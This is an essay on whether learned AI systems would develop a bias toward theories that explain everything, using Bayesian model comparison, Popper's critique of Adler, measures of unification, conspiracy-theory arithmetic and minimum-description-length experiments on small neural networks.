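# Would Learned Systems Develop a Bias Toward Theories That Explain Everything?

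## What it means for a learner to favour theories that explain everything

Scientists, doctors and detectives often prefer one explanation that accounts for many facts to several that account for one fact each. This preference has served science well. Newton's law of gravitation explains both the tides and the orbits of the planets, and physicists count that breadth among its merits. But astrologers and conspiracy theorists also admire a single idea for how much it seems to explain. People who prize breadth too highly tend to overgeneralize, which means applying a pattern to cases it does not fit or extending it beyond the evidence.

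Artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn from data, from human writing and from human approval of their answers, so they could acquire the same preference and take it too far. Whether they would depends partly on how they learn and partly on an older question in the philosophy of science, which is when explaining more makes a theory better rather than only making it look better. A little probability theory is enough to state that question exactly.

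### Scoring an explanation

Here, an explanation is an account that assigns probabilities to what an observer will see. Its scope is the range of facts it is meant to cover. For example, the suspicion that a friend's coin has two heads is an explanation with very narrow scope. It gives heads a probability of 1 and tails 0.

How far to believe an explanation depends on two numbers. The prior is its probability before the new evidence comes in. The likelihood is the probability that the explanation gave to the evidence that then turned up. Bayes' rule combines them, and for two rival explanations, A and B, it takes a simple form:

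odds after the evidence = odds before × (likelihood under A ÷ likelihood under B)

Jefferys and Berger (1992), in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, apply the rule to a prankster who offers to toss a coin to decide who does a chore, and who wins if it lands heads. Suppose a trick coin and a fair coin seem equally likely at the start. One head makes the trick coin twice as probable as the fair one, because the trick coin always lands heads and the fair coin does so only half the time. Five heads in a row make the odds 32 to 1 in favour of the trick coin, but a single tail at any point rules it out.

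Under the rule, a theory loses support only when some rival gave the data a higher probability. Costa (2025) argues in *Evidence and Elimination* that this is the right way to understand what scientists do when they say an experiment has refuted a theory.

Multiplying small probabilities soon becomes awkward, so statisticians often take logarithms. An explanation that gave probability *p* to what happened pays log₂(1/*p*) bits: one bit for a probability of a half, two for a quarter, about ten for a thousandth. Low totals are good, and the bits from independent observations simply add up. The gap between two explanations' totals is what the statistician I. J. Good called the weight of evidence. (Bits can also measure how long a theory takes to state, which leads to the idea of description length.)

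### Sharp theories and loose ones

An all-explaining theory is one that its supporters offer as the single account of a very wide range of facts. It may be sharp, ruling out a great deal, or loose, fitting almost any outcome. The best-known complaint about loose theories comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In *Science*, Popper (1957) recalled describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler in Vienna in 1919. Adler traced behaviour to feelings of inferiority, and the case did not seem to Popper to fit that theory. Adler easily explained it anyway, though he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that he supposed Adler would now add this case to the count.

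Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save the child. On Adler's theory, both men felt inferior and needed to prove their daring, the first by committing a crime and the second by attempting a rescue. Sigmund Freud's theory explained both men's behaviour just as easily, by repression in the first and sublimation in the second. Admirers thought this was the best thing about the two theories, but Popper came to think that "this apparent strength was in fact their weakness". Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, implied that stars near the sun would look slightly out of place during an eclipse. Nobody before Einstein would have expected that, and the photographs of 1919 could have shown it to be false. Popper accepted that Freud and Adler had seen some things correctly, but he argued that their clinical cases could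 not count as support, because no case could have counted against the theories.

We can quantify the complaint with probabilities. In an experiment with ten possible outcomes, a sharp theory might give one outcome a probability of 0.9 and split the remaining 0.1 evenly among the other nine, about 0.011 each. A loose theory would give every outcome 0.1. We call the result a hit if the sharp theory's most probable outcome occurs and a miss otherwise.

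| What happens | Probability under the sharp theory | Probability under the loose theory | Bits paid, sharp and loose | Evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hit | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.15 and 3.32 | sharp, 9 to 1 |
| One miss | 0.011 | 0.1 | 6.49 and 3.32 | loose, 9 to 1 |
| Three hits | 0.729 | 0.001 | 0.46 and 9.97 | sharp, 729 to 1 |
| Two hits and a miss | 0.009 | 0.001 | 6.80 and 9.97 | sharp, 9 to 1 |

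The loose theory fits all four rows but scores worse than the sharp theory on three of them. If the ten outcomes really are equally likely, though, the loose theory should win, because the sharp theory is right only once in ten tries and falls behind by about 2.5 bits per observation on average. The result also depends on priors. Someone who initially thought the loose theory a hundred times more probable would, after three correct predictions by the sharp theory, favour the sharp one by only about 7 to 1.

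The odds of 9 to 1 also depend on choosing the sharp theory before seeing the first result. There are ten possible sharp theories of this kind, one for each outcome, and averaged together they give every outcome a probability of 0.1, the same as the loose theory does. If a person waits for the first result and then adopts whichever sharp theory matches it, that result is not evidence for the sharp theory over the loose one, and only later results can help decide between them.

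Adler's admirers made a related mistake. If a theory fits any of ten outcomes equally well, its likelihood for each is 0.1. An admirer who sees the outcome first, and is persuaded by the theory's explanation of it, might put that likelihood at 0.9. But the admirer would have done the same for each of the other nine outcomes, so the probabilities would total 9, when they must total 1. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, writes that Bayes' theorem rewards models by "how much they predicted the data that occurred", and an explanation given after the outcome is known doesn't count as a prediction.

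Newton's mechanics applied widely and made precise predictions. According to Smith's *Closing the Loop*, by the end of the nineteenth century astronomers could use it to predict the positions of the planets to within roughly 2 or 3 arc seconds (an arc second is 1/3,600 of a degree), about a hundred times better than Johannes Kepler's earlier rules allowed. Yet when Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Newton's followers kept the theory and proposed an unseen planet, which a critic could say looks much like Adler's handling of the difficult child. Popper held that in practice one conflicting observation is never enough to discard a theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains. But the astronomers also had to test their explanation. On Smith's account, any hidden body or force they proposed had to have effects besides the one it was meant to explain, and they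 had to confirm at least some of them. They looked for the planet where the theory predicted it would be, and found Neptune.

Mercury's orbit was harder to explain. After astronomers had allowed for the pull of the other planets, the point of the orbit closest to the sun still moved forward about 43 arc seconds a century more than Newton's theory predicted. They suggested another unseen planet, rings of matter around the sun, a slightly flattened sun, and even a small change to Newton's law. Each idea included a quantity that its supporters could adjust to match the observations. Jefferys and Berger compare this "fudged Newtonian" theory with Einstein's, which predicted 42.9 arc seconds and had nothing to adjust. To represent a theory that could have accommodated almost any value, they spread its predictions in a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation (width) of about 50 arc seconds.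 The figure measured in the 1920s, 41.6, was compatible with both theories but favoured Einstein's by 28.6 to 1. Jefferys and Berger admit that choosing the width is troubling, but it makes little difference here, because the width that suits the fudged theory best still leaves the odds at nearly 28 to 1.

Whether a theory is sharp depends on the repairs its supporters allow themselves, and a theory can go from sharp to loose while keeping its name. Popper thought this had happened to Marx's theory of history. He argued that its early predictions were testable and failed, and that its followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree.

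### Why saying more never makes a theory more probable

Even a precise theory usually becomes less likely to be true when it is extended to cover more. A law about planets and tides includes every claim that the same law makes about planets alone, plus claims about tides, so it can be wrong in more ways. If the part about planets has a probability of 0.9, and the part about tides has a probability of 0.8 given that the first part is true, the whole law has a probability of 0.72. Because no probability exceeds 1, multiplying by the second factor can never raise the total.

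Popper accepted that science, in seeking informative theories, seeks improbable ones. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen went further, arguing that if telling us more about the world never makes a theory more probable, then explaining more is no reason to believe it. McCain and Poston (2024), in *Explanatory Reasoning and Informativeness*, reply that this argument would rule out far too much, because anyone who learns something less than certain adds an uncertain belief to safer ones. Someone does this, for example, when they find the pizza gone from the refrigerator and conclude that a roommate ate it.

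Their other reply matters more for judging breadth. The rule compares a theory with a part of itself, but scientists usually choose between rivals. Physicists, for example, replaced Kepler's law with Newton's rather than adding one to the other. Between rivals, the theory that explains more can end up much more probable. McCain and Poston suppose two competing explanations of two facts, with priors of 0.3 and 0.7. The explanation with the lower prior gives each fact a probability of 0.9, while its rival gives each only 0.3. After both facts are observed, the first explanation's probability rises from 0.3 to about 0.79. That reply seems right, and it implies that a learner favours all-explaining theories too much only when it believes them more than their priors and likelihoods warrant.

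People have several reasons to want breadth anyway. One law is easier to remember and use than fifty. A broad theory that makes precise predictions can also fail more tests, so passing them is stronger evidence for it. Breadth may also bring unification, the degree to which an explanation makes different facts predict one another, judged before the data are seen. *From Probability to Consilience* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2020) places values of this sort within Bayesian reasoning. A philosophy preprint, *Explanatory Inference Un-Locke-d*, adds that people have reason to keep a unifying theory once they believe it, because giving it up would mean revising their beliefs about everything it covers. That may be why astronomers looked for an eighth planet before they doubted Newton's theory, but the same reluctance would also protect a broad theory that was wrong.

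A theory that seems to explain everything can also be a pleasure to hold. Popper compared the study of Marx, Freud or Adler to a conversion, after which the believer saw confirming instances everywhere. This pleasure comes from explaining facts people already have, and some psychologists suspect that ordinary judgement also focuses on such facts. Khemlani, Johnson and colleagues (2024) report that people appear to prefer explanations that predict fewer effects nobody has yet observed. However, Stephan (2023), in six experiments with 2,200 participants, found this preference less robust than earlier work claimed, so it is not safe to rely on. If the preference is real, people want an explanation to cover what has happened without predicting what else they should find, which would make loose theories more appealing.

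### Where an AI system could have the bias

A preference for theories that explain everything could appear in what an AI system's neural network learns, in how the system judges explanations people give it, or in the explanations it writes.

A neural network is a program that adjusts a very large number of internal quantities until its outputs fit a set of examples. Many different settings will usually fit, and a learner's inductive bias is the kind of solution it tends to choose when the data allow several. Jefferys and Berger give an example from 1608, when Galileo rolled a ball down a slope from various heights and recorded how far it then flew. A simple quadratic curve passes close to all seven of his surviving measurements, while a sixth-degree polynomial passes through every one exactly but gives implausible answers for greater heights. The seven points alone do not determine which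 curve to use for new heights. A learner with a bias towards all-explaining theories would tend to settle on one rule for everything when several separate rules fitted the examples equally well, and it would apply that rule to new cases where it fails. A system could have this bias without holding opinions about theories or using words.

A language model (a network trained to produce text) could show this bias when it judges explanations or when it writes them. If a user gave it two accounts of the same events and asked which is more likely to be true, a biased model would give the broader account too much credit, as Adler's admirers did with his theory. If the user asked it for an explanation, it would make sweeping claims or offer one cause for facts that have several.

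Evidence about one of these does not settle the others. A clinician might treat patients by a hundred rules of thumb and still write up every case in the language of a single theory. Similarly, a language model could predict text using many small, local regularities, yet write grand unified accounts. It could do so because people wrote many such accounts and because raters liked them during approval training, in which developers adjust a model according to human or machine ratings of its answers. A network might also rely on one rule far too widely and still write a cautious paragraph about the limits of general theories when a user asks. Experiments on what models write therefore provide little evidence by themselves about what their networks have learned, and a test on a small network that fits curves provides little evidence about how a chatbot will rate a conspiracy theory.

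There are three main views on whether learned systems would favour broad theories too strongly. The first is that they would, because connecting facts is so often a sign of being right, and so often pleases human readers, that a learner would come to value it for its own sake. The second is that training to predict corrects this bias, since a theory broader than the facts support keeps making bad predictions, which training penalises. The third is that neural networks tend instead towards patchworks of local rules, and are more likely to miss a general theory than to invent one.

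## The case that learned systems would put too much weight on connecting facts

A theory that connects many facts is often right, and the view that AI systems would favour broad theories too strongly starts from this observation. Philosophers have been trying to explain why such theories are often right since the nineteenth century. Their best answer also shows how a person or a machine could give connections too much weight.

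### Why unification counts as evidence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Whewell* describes the Cambridge scholar's three tests for a theory: it should predict things nobody has yet observed, explain kinds of facts that its inventors did not have in mind, and become more coherent over time. Whewell valued the second test above the first and called it consilience, meaning that conclusions drawn from different kinds of facts "jump together". His prime example was Newton's law of gravitation. He went too far in writing that such cases give us "a conviction that the truth of our hypothesis is certain", since Mercury's orbit later showed that Newton's law was not exactly true. But his test does exclude Adler's explanation of the difficult child, because Adler did not have to predict anything about the case before somebody described it to him.

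In the twentieth century, philosophers turned from evidence to understanding. Michael Friedman argued in 1974 that science helps us understand the world by reducing the number of separate facts we have to accept without explanation. His way of counting them ran into technical problems, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, and Philip Kitcher proposed counting patterns of argument instead. In Kitcher's *Explanatory Unification and Causal Structure* (1989), a pattern is a template with blanks and rules for filling them. For example, biologists often explain that two groups of organisms share a trait because both inherited it from a common ancestor, and only the groups and the trait change from one explanation to the next. On this view, science unifies our beliefs when it derives many conclusions from a few patterns that strictly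 limit what can fill the blanks.

Kitcher saw that an "obsessive unifier" might impose unity on a world that lacks it. *Kitcher and the Obsessive Unifier* (Roland 2008) shows how hard this is to rule out. It puts "God willed that" in front of each premise in every pattern of argument in science, and adds the premise that whatever God wills happens. All the old conclusions still follow from the same number of patterns, and the blanks in the patterns are no easier to fill. The new patterns also resemble one another more than the old ones did, so they do at least as well by Kitcher's standard, and perhaps better. They predict nothing new, but anyone who judged explanations by their shared form would have no reason to reject them.

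People can also trust unification too little. In the 1920s and 1930s, supporters of Alfred Wegener showed that drifting continents would tie together facts about rocks, living things and ancient climates. Geologists dismissed the idea because they thought they had a compelling argument that continents could not move. Kitcher uses the episode to show that unification cannot override strong objections. But continents do move, and anyone who learned from such cases might reasonably come to trust unification more.

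How much more is a question for probability theory. According to Myrvold (2003), in *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification*, a theory unifies two facts to the extent that it makes one of them more informative about the other than it was before. One of his examples is Mars, which takes 1.88 years to travel once around the sky and appears to go backwards for a while every 2.14 years. In the simplest version of Ptolemy's ancient system, which had the Earth at the centre, these are two separate settings, and knowing one tells an astronomer nothing about the other. In Copernicus's system, Mars seems to go backwards when the Earth overtakes it, so the first number fixes the second:

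1 ÷ (1 − 1/1.88) = 2.14 years

Suppose an astronomer had thought twenty different intervals equally likely. Once the astronomer knows the first number, Copernicus's theory gives the correct interval a probability of 1, while the simple Ptolemaic theory still gives it 1/20. The connection therefore favors Copernicus's theory by 20 to 1, or about 4.3 bits. Ptolemy noticed that the planets' motions followed the sun's, and he built the relation into his full system as an extra condition. That version fits just as well, but it should have a lower prior, because the simple theory gave no reason to expect the condition.

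Myrvold proves that the support two facts give a theory is the sum of the support from each fact and the degree to which the theory unifies them. The unification term follows from Bayes' rule, so no separate rule favouring unification is needed. In a footnote, he imagines a preacher who urges a Bayesian to have more confidence in unifying theories but, when questioned, says he means "exactly as much as you would anyway". A learner that adds a further bonus for unification counts the same evidence twice.

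Myrvold's later paper, *On the Evidential Import of Unification* (2017), distinguishes this kind of unification from tracing facts to a common origin. A common origin supports a theory only if it also makes the facts informative about one another. Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid, in *Unification and Surprise*, argue that Myrvold takes too narrow a view of what counts as evidence, and Forster, in *Discussion*, thinks that predictive accuracy explains the value of unification better than Bayesian support does. I. J. Good's weight of evidence gives nearly the same result as Myrvold's measure, but it depends on how much better the theory unifies the facts than its rivals do.

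### Four parts of a belief

Wojtowicz and DeDeo offer a way to see where a second count could come from. They take the logarithm of an explanation's probability after the evidence and split it into four parts (plus a constant that is the same for every explanation):

log p(E | x) = descriptiveness + co-explanation + theoretical values + context

E is the explanation and x stands for all the observed facts, x₁ to xₙ. The first two parts depend on those facts:

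descriptiveness = log p(x₁ | E) + … + log p(xₙ | E)

co-explanation = log [ p(x | E) ÷ (p(x₁ | E) × … × p(xₙ | E)) ]

Descriptiveness measures how well an explanation predicts each fact taken alone. A school does something similar when it averages a student's grades, treating each as a separate sign of ability. This often works well, but a person who considers only descriptiveness will treat five newspaper reports copied from one source as five independent pieces of evidence.

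Co-explanation measures how much better an explanation predicts the facts together than it predicts them one by one. When economists noticed that unemployment and inflation tended to move in opposite directions, some proposed a law linking them, the Phillips curve. Explanations that included the law scored higher on co-explanation, because one figure now seemed predictable from the other.

Theoretical values are features that a person can judge before seeing the data. They include simplicity, power and unification. Power is the descriptiveness an explanation would have on average if it were true, and unification is the co-explanation it would have on average if it were true. Because unification is calculated as if the explanation were true, a false theory can have a very high value. The last part, context, covers background knowledge, such as our expectation that diseases cause symptoms and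 not the other way round.

Adding the parts with equal weights gives the same answer as Bayes' rule. Wojtowicz and DeDeo argue that unequal weights produce characteristic mistakes. One is overgeneralization, which they trace to overvaluing co-explanation relative to descriptiveness, or to overvaluing unification. In one of their examples, doctors use a patient's temperature and blood oxygen to choose between possible diseases. The two readings can be related the way one disease predicts, even though both fall somewhat outside the range typical of that disease. A doctor who gives the relation too much weight will diagnose that disease anyway.

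Wojtowicz and DeDeo's other main example is conspiracy theories, where the neglected value is simplicity. They distinguish having few causes from connecting everything. One hidden cause might explain all the facts. Several simple causes might each explain a few facts unrelated to the rest. Or an elaborate web of hidden causes might connect everything, as in many conspiracy theories. Such a theory looks simple at first because it connects all the visible facts, but its supporters have to keep adding assumptions to deal with contrary evidence and to explain why the cover-up has held. Wojtowicz and DeDeo do not consider it a fault to value connections, and they note that some conspiracies turn out to be real. Studies of conspiracy belief can test whether believers do weigh connections too heavily.

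The split between co-explanation and descriptiveness depends on how the facts are listed. If doctors recorded temperature minus oxygen as a single quantity, some of an explanation's credit would move from co-explanation to descriptiveness, while the total stayed the same. This shift doesn't matter when the two have equal weights, but it can change a person's conclusion when the weights are unequal. That is a good reason to think unequal weights are a mistake, but it also makes the mistake harder to define for a neural network, which has no agreed list of facts.

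### A hidden cause behind rising shares

A small example shows how much the weights can matter. Suppose a trader sees the shares of several unrelated companies all rise on the same day and considers two explanations. One is chance, under which each share rises independently with probability 0.5. The other is that a secret group manipulates the market, in which case all the shares rise with probability 0.45, all fall with probability 0.45, and the remaining 0.1 is spread evenly over the mixed results. The trader gives chance a prior of 1/2 and manipulation a prior of 1/64. The rest goes to other explanations, which we ignore here.

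Each share, taken alone, has a probability of 0.5 of rising under either explanation, so descriptiveness cannot separate them. Co-explanation can. If *n* shares all rise, the odds of manipulation against chance are:

(1/64 ÷ 1/2) × (0.45 ÷ 0.5ⁿ) = (1/32) × (0.45 × 2ⁿ)

The second bracket is the co-explanation, written as a ratio instead of in bits. A trader who counts it twice will square it.

| Shares that all rose | Correct odds | Odds with co-explanation counted twice |
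|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.9 to 1 for chance | 2.5 to 1 for chance |
| 4 | 4.4 to 1 for chance | 1.6 to 1 for manipulation |
| 6 | 1.1 to 1 for chance | 26 to 1 for manipulation |
| 7 | 1.8 to 1 for manipulation | 104 to 1 for manipulation |
| 10 | 14 to 1 for manipulation | about 6,600 to 1 for manipulation |

With correct weights, manipulation becomes a better explanation than chance at seven shares, but the second trader, who counts co-explanation twice, switches to it at four. That trader therefore picks the wrong explanation from four to six shares and is far too confident in the right one from seven on. A bonus for unification in the prior can cause similar errors. With four shares, the manipulation theory has about 2.25 bits of unification and chance has none, and adding those bits to the prior is just enough to put manipulation ahead.

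To turn the single cause into a web, suppose the manipulators need one more accomplice for every share, and each accomplice has a one-half probability of existing. Each new rising share doubles the odds in favour of manipulation, and each new accomplice halves them. With correct weights, the odds therefore stay at 71 to 1 in favour of chance however many shares rise. If co-explanation is counted twice, each new share multiplies the odds of manipulation by four and the accomplice halves the result, so the odds double with every share. The web then seems more likely than chance once eight shares have risen, and more convincing with every share after that. This supports Wojtowicz and DeDeo's account of conspiracy theories, because the believer counts the extra assumptions against the theory but is still persuaded.

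Their account of overgeneralization fits less well here. If nine of ten shares rise and one falls, that result is about ten times less probable under manipulation than under chance. A trader who counts co-explanation twice will treat it as a hundred times less probable, and so should give up the theory sooner than a careful trader. Putting too much weight on co-explanation protects a theory from exceptions that are merely unlikely one by one, like the patient's unusual readings, but not from exceptions that break the pattern. People who still believe in the manipulators after the tenth share falls must be making some other mistake, perhaps leaving that share out or deciding that the manipulators let it fall to avoid suspicion.

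### How a machine could acquire the wrong weights

Wojtowicz and DeDeo write about people and mention machines only near the end, where they ask whether explanatory values could help machines explain as well as predict. The claim that AI systems would put too much weight on connecting facts therefore extends their argument, and it needs an explanation of how the systems would acquire that bias.

Wojtowicz and DeDeo's framework has already been used in AI research, though for another purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, apply it to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies what causes a neural network to behave as it does. They mention a case in which two research teams produced apparently valid but incompatible explanations of the same model. To help researchers choose in such cases, they combine the framework's values with others from the philosophy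 of science. These include fruitfulness, or success with data that were not available when the explanation was proposed, and being hard to vary, which means that no small change to the explanation would improve its balance of accuracy and complexity. They also ask whether an explanation appeals to general laws.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that current interpretability methods often neglect simplicity, unification, co-explanation and general principles, and recommend paying more attention to them. If they are right, researchers in this field put too little weight on connecting facts, the opposite of the conspiracy theorist's fault. Their advice concerns how people should judge explanations of networks, so it is not evidence of any bias in the networks themselves. But they also distinguish virtues, the features of explanations that reliably indicate truth, from values, the features that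 scientists prize in practice. Training on human writing and human approval could pass on people's values to learned systems, whether or not those values are also virtues.

Learned systems could acquire this bias more directly by imitating people. A language model first learns to predict what people write, including their mistakes. Suppose the training text contains thousands of comments about days when several shares rose together, and the commentators typically start to blame manipulation when four shares rise. A model that predicts these comments accurately will also switch to that explanation at four. A model that switched at seven would reason better about the market but predict the text less accurately, so training would push its threshold back toward four.

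Even if every writer reasons well, what people choose to write down may bias a model. Someone who finds one cause behind seven events is more likely to publish than someone who finds seven unrelated causes, so the model's training data would contain a higher share of successful unifying explanations than the world does. But human writing also includes statistics textbooks, refutations of astrology and Popper's complaints about Adler. A model could learn from these to argue against grand theories, and which habit it showed might depend on how the user worded the question. Imitation could plausibly transmit the bias, but we can't tell from this argument alone how strong it would be.

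Training on human approval could add to this bias. Wojtowicz and DeDeo suggest that we experience explanatory values as feelings, often pleasant ones, that signal we have found a good answer. Suppose a rater compares two accounts of why a company failed. One traces everything to the founder's arrogance, and the other lists five unrelated problems. The first may feel more satisfying, and the rater usually can't test it on companies that have not failed yet. If the rater scores accounts by how satisfying they feel, training will make the model more likely to write satisfying ones.

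Even a slight preference among raters could have a large effect. Suppose raters choose the more connected of two equally accurate explanations 55% of the time, or odds of 11 to 9, and each round of training multiplies the model's odds of writing the connected kind by the same ratio. A model that began by writing both kinds equally often would write the connected kind about 88% of the time after ten rounds. Actual training is more complicated, and developers usually limit how far it can move a model from its earlier behaviour. Raters may also mark down answers that claim too much, or have a correct answer to check against. Research on flattery and overstated findings in language models gives some idea of whether the preference for connection outweighs these restraints.

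Both routes bias how a system judges or writes explanations, but neither implies that the network has learned to rely on one broad rule where it needs several.

### Theories that fit anything

A serious objection is that the theories that worried Popper were loose ones, and by Wojtowicz and DeDeo's formula a theory that fits anything has low unification. Suppose a looser version of the manipulation theory makes every combination of rises and falls equally likely. Knowing that six shares rose then gives no information about the seventh. The theory makes the same predictions as chance, whatever its supporters say about secret meetings. Its co-explanation is therefore zero, and doubling the weight on co-explanation would not help it.

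Myrvold's measure has a similar consequence for a theory that simply lists the facts. If a theory makes every fact certain, learning one of them cannot make another more probable, so the theory does not unify them. (The same is true of Copernicus's system once an astronomer has filled in every number. Its advantage shows up in the version that leaves the planets' periods and orbits to be measured.)

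The objection is correct, so two different faults can make people believe too strongly in theories that explain everything. One is wrong weights, which favour theories that do connect the facts but started out improbable, like the original manipulation theory. The other is careless scoring of fit, which favours loose theories. With seven shares there are 128 possible patterns of rises and falls, and a supporter of the loose theory can explain any of them by saying which shares the manipulators pushed up and which they held down to hide their tracks. Like Adler's admirers, the supporter may see one pattern, feel that the theory made it quite likely, and give it a probability of 0.45 when the theory gave it 1/128. The theory then gets credit for nearly six bits of co-explanation when it has none.

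Human preferences may encourage this second fault if people prefer explanations that predict few unobserved effects, though Stephan's results leave that preference in doubt. Wojtowicz and DeDeo discuss an experiment about a woman called Lois who paints her nails in the shower. She might be protecting an antique rug from spills, or she might have obsessive-compulsive disorder, which would connect this habit with many others that nobody has observed. People tended to prefer the rug explanation, and Wojtowicz and DeDeo take this as a sign that people can see unification as a fault.

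Approval training seems more likely to teach careless scoring than wrong weights. A rater sees a finished explanation next to the facts it explains, and usually cannot tell whether it would have fitted other facts just as well. Imitation could teach either fault, since people commit both. A tester could try to tell the two faults apart by asking a model, before it sees any results, how probable each pattern of rises and falls would be under each explanation. A model that scores fit carelessly might give probabilities that add up to far more than 1. If a model's only fault is wrong weights, its probabilities will add up to 1, but it will still blame the manipulators after four rising shares instead of seven.

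## The case that training to predict corrects theories that are too broad

A language model may learn to overrate broad theories from the people it imitates and the raters who score it. But most of its training consists of predicting text, and other networks train mostly by predicting labels or measurements. On this view, the errors of a theory that covers too much add up until the network stops using it, so overgeneralization should fade as data accumulate. How soon it fades depends on how much simpler the broad theory is than its rivals and how often it is wrong.

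### Counting the bits in a theory

Suppose a doctor wants to tell a colleague how a drug worked in thousands of patients, using as few bits as possible. The colleague already has the patients' records and needs only the outcomes. The doctor can first describe a theory of when the drug works, and then use the theory's probabilities to encode the outcomes, which takes fewer bits the more probable the theory made them. The description length is the sum of the two parts:

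description length = bits to state the theory + bits to state the data given the theory

A more elaborate theory takes longer to state but can shorten the message about the outcomes. In 1978 Jorma Rissanen proposed choosing the theory that gives the shortest combined length, a principle known as minimum description length. If a theory that takes *L* bits to state has a prior probability of 2⁻ᴸ, the theory this principle chooses is also the most probable one given the evidence under Bayes' rule.

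Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a neural network as if it made this choice, and work out how the choice changes with the amount of data. For *N* cases, the average total is:

*L* + *N* × (*H* + *D*)

*H* is the number of bits per case that even a perfect theory would need, because some outcomes are partly random. *D* is the number of extra bits per case that a theory loses because its probabilities are wrong. *H* is the same for every theory, so the choice depends only on *L* + *N* × *D*. On a graph, each theory is a straight line that starts at *L* and climbs by *D* with every new case. When there are few cases, the theory that is quickest to state has the lowest total even if it predicts rather badly. When there are many, the best predictor does, however long it is. The lines for two theories cross at:

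*N* = difference in *L* ÷ difference in *D*

In the doctor's case, a broad rule might be that the drug nearly always works. Suppose this rule takes 100 bits to state and loses 0.05 bits per patient, about the loss expected if the drug failed in one patient in 180. A second rule adds a list of the rare conditions in which the drug fails. It takes 600 bits to state and loses nothing. The two rules have the same total at 500 ÷ 0.05 = 10,000 patients, and with more patients the second rule's total is lower.

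| Patients seen | Total for the broad rule | Total for the rule with exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 150 bits | 600 bits |
| 5,000 | 350 bits | 600 bits |
| 10,000 | 600 bits | 600 bits |
| 20,000 | 1,100 bits | 600 bits |
| 100,000 | 5,100 bits | 600 bits |

The learner keeps the broad rule until it has seen 10,000 patients, and by then the drug has failed more than fifty times. Until that point, treating the failures as bad luck takes fewer bits than explaining them. The learner then changes quickly. From 200 patients before the crossing to 200 patients after it, the odds go from about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the broad rule, a lead of 10 bits, to about 1,000 to 1 against it.

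If the exceptions were ten times as common, one patient in 18, the broad rule would lose about 0.31 bits per patient and the learner would drop it after about 1,600 patients. If they were ten times rarer, one in 1,800, the learner would keep the rule until about 73,000. We should therefore expect overgeneralization wherever exceptions are rare in the data. Only relevant cases count towards *N*. A language model's training data may contain an enormous amount of text but include a particular exception only a dozen times.

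Loose theories do much worse. In the earlier example with ten possible outcomes, the loose theory loses about 2.5 bits per case if the sharp theory's probabilities are correct, so a head start of 500 bits would be gone after about 200 cases. Training to predict should quickly remove the kind of theory Popper complained about, if the learner has to state its probabilities in advance. The broad theories that last are nearly correct, like Newton's law of gravity before anyone had measured Mercury's orbit closely.

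### Digits, colours and watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested whether real networks change their rules when this arithmetic implies they should. They trained small networks to classify handwritten digits as either 5 or more, or less than 5. Besides the digit's shape, the images could contain two other cues, colour and a watermark. In one group of images, red digits were 5 or more and green digits were less than 5, while in a second group the colours were reversed. The watermark was a column of 32 pixels down the right-hand edge, with a different set of patterns for each group. A watermark does not give the answer alone, but a network that has memorised which patterns belong to which group can combine the watermark with the colour to work out the answer.

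The first test left out the watermarks and took three quarters of the images from one group. Colour then gave the right answer 75% of the time, and shape always did. Colour is very easy to learn, but a network that relies on it loses about 0.81 bits per image. Networks trained on few images relied on colour, while those trained on more relied on shape. The second view predicts this correction, since the networks stopped using a crude rule once its errors added more loss than learning to read handwriting did.

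In the second test the two groups were the same size, so colour alone was useless. The experimenters also flipped the label on 15% of the images, so shape could be right at most 85% of the time. They coloured each digit to match its final label, so colour and watermark together always gave that label, but a network had to memorise 100 patterns to use them. With a moderate amount of data the networks relied on shape, but with more data they switched to the watermarks. This made them worse at the original task, because a network that depends on memorised watermarks will fail on images with unfamiliar ones, while a network that relies on shape will still do well.

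To predict when the networks would switch, Marty and colleagues needed to know how many bits it takes to state each rule. They trained networks on growing sets of images in which only one cue was informative, and added up the networks' extra loss, in bits, on new images until their predictions stopped improving. By this measure, a rule is simple if networks learn it from few examples. Across many versions of the task, with different amounts of noise and numbers of watermarks, the predicted and actual switching points correlated at 0.976. However, the networks shifted gradually from one cue to another, while the theory predicted a sudden change.

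The correlation is impressive, but this measure of simplicity comes from the same kind of network whose behaviour it predicts, so it does not show that networks prefer what a person would call simple. The networks were also tiny, with two hidden layers, and their cues were neatly separate, unlike many cues in real tasks. Still, the experiment supports the basic account that a network drops a rule when the rule's accumulated errors outweigh the difficulty of learning a better one.

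It also shows why "corrects" overstates what prediction does. Training favours whatever best predicts the training data. It can therefore discard a broad rule that is wrong, but it can also replace one that would have worked elsewhere with a long list of local facts. The broad rule is learned only when there is enough data to rule out the crude shortcut but too little to make the list worth learning.

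### Learning the exceptions in a language

Networks also go from broad to narrow while they train repeatedly on the same data. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, invented a language whose sentences take one word from each of four categories, always in the same order. The third and fourth categories each divide into halves and then into quarters, and a word from one quarter of the third can come only before words from the matching quarter of the fourth. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, for 150,000 steps. By step 24,000 it had sorted words into these two categories, but it treated all the words in each as alike. It separated the halves by step 69,000 and the quarters by step 134,000. None of the quarters was rare, yet the transformer kept overgeneralizing for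 most of its training.

People learning a real language also have no list of sentences to avoid. English speakers say "Tom tickled me" but not "Tom laughed me", and a learner who has heard the first might well try the second. In *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, Wang, Shi and Misra (2026) trained language models on conversations between children and their caregivers, and found that the models avoided such mistakes without anyone marking them as wrong. Prediction makes this possible because a model's probabilities must total 1. Giving probability to a phrase that nobody uses leaves less for the phrases people do use, so the model predicts ordinary sentences less well.

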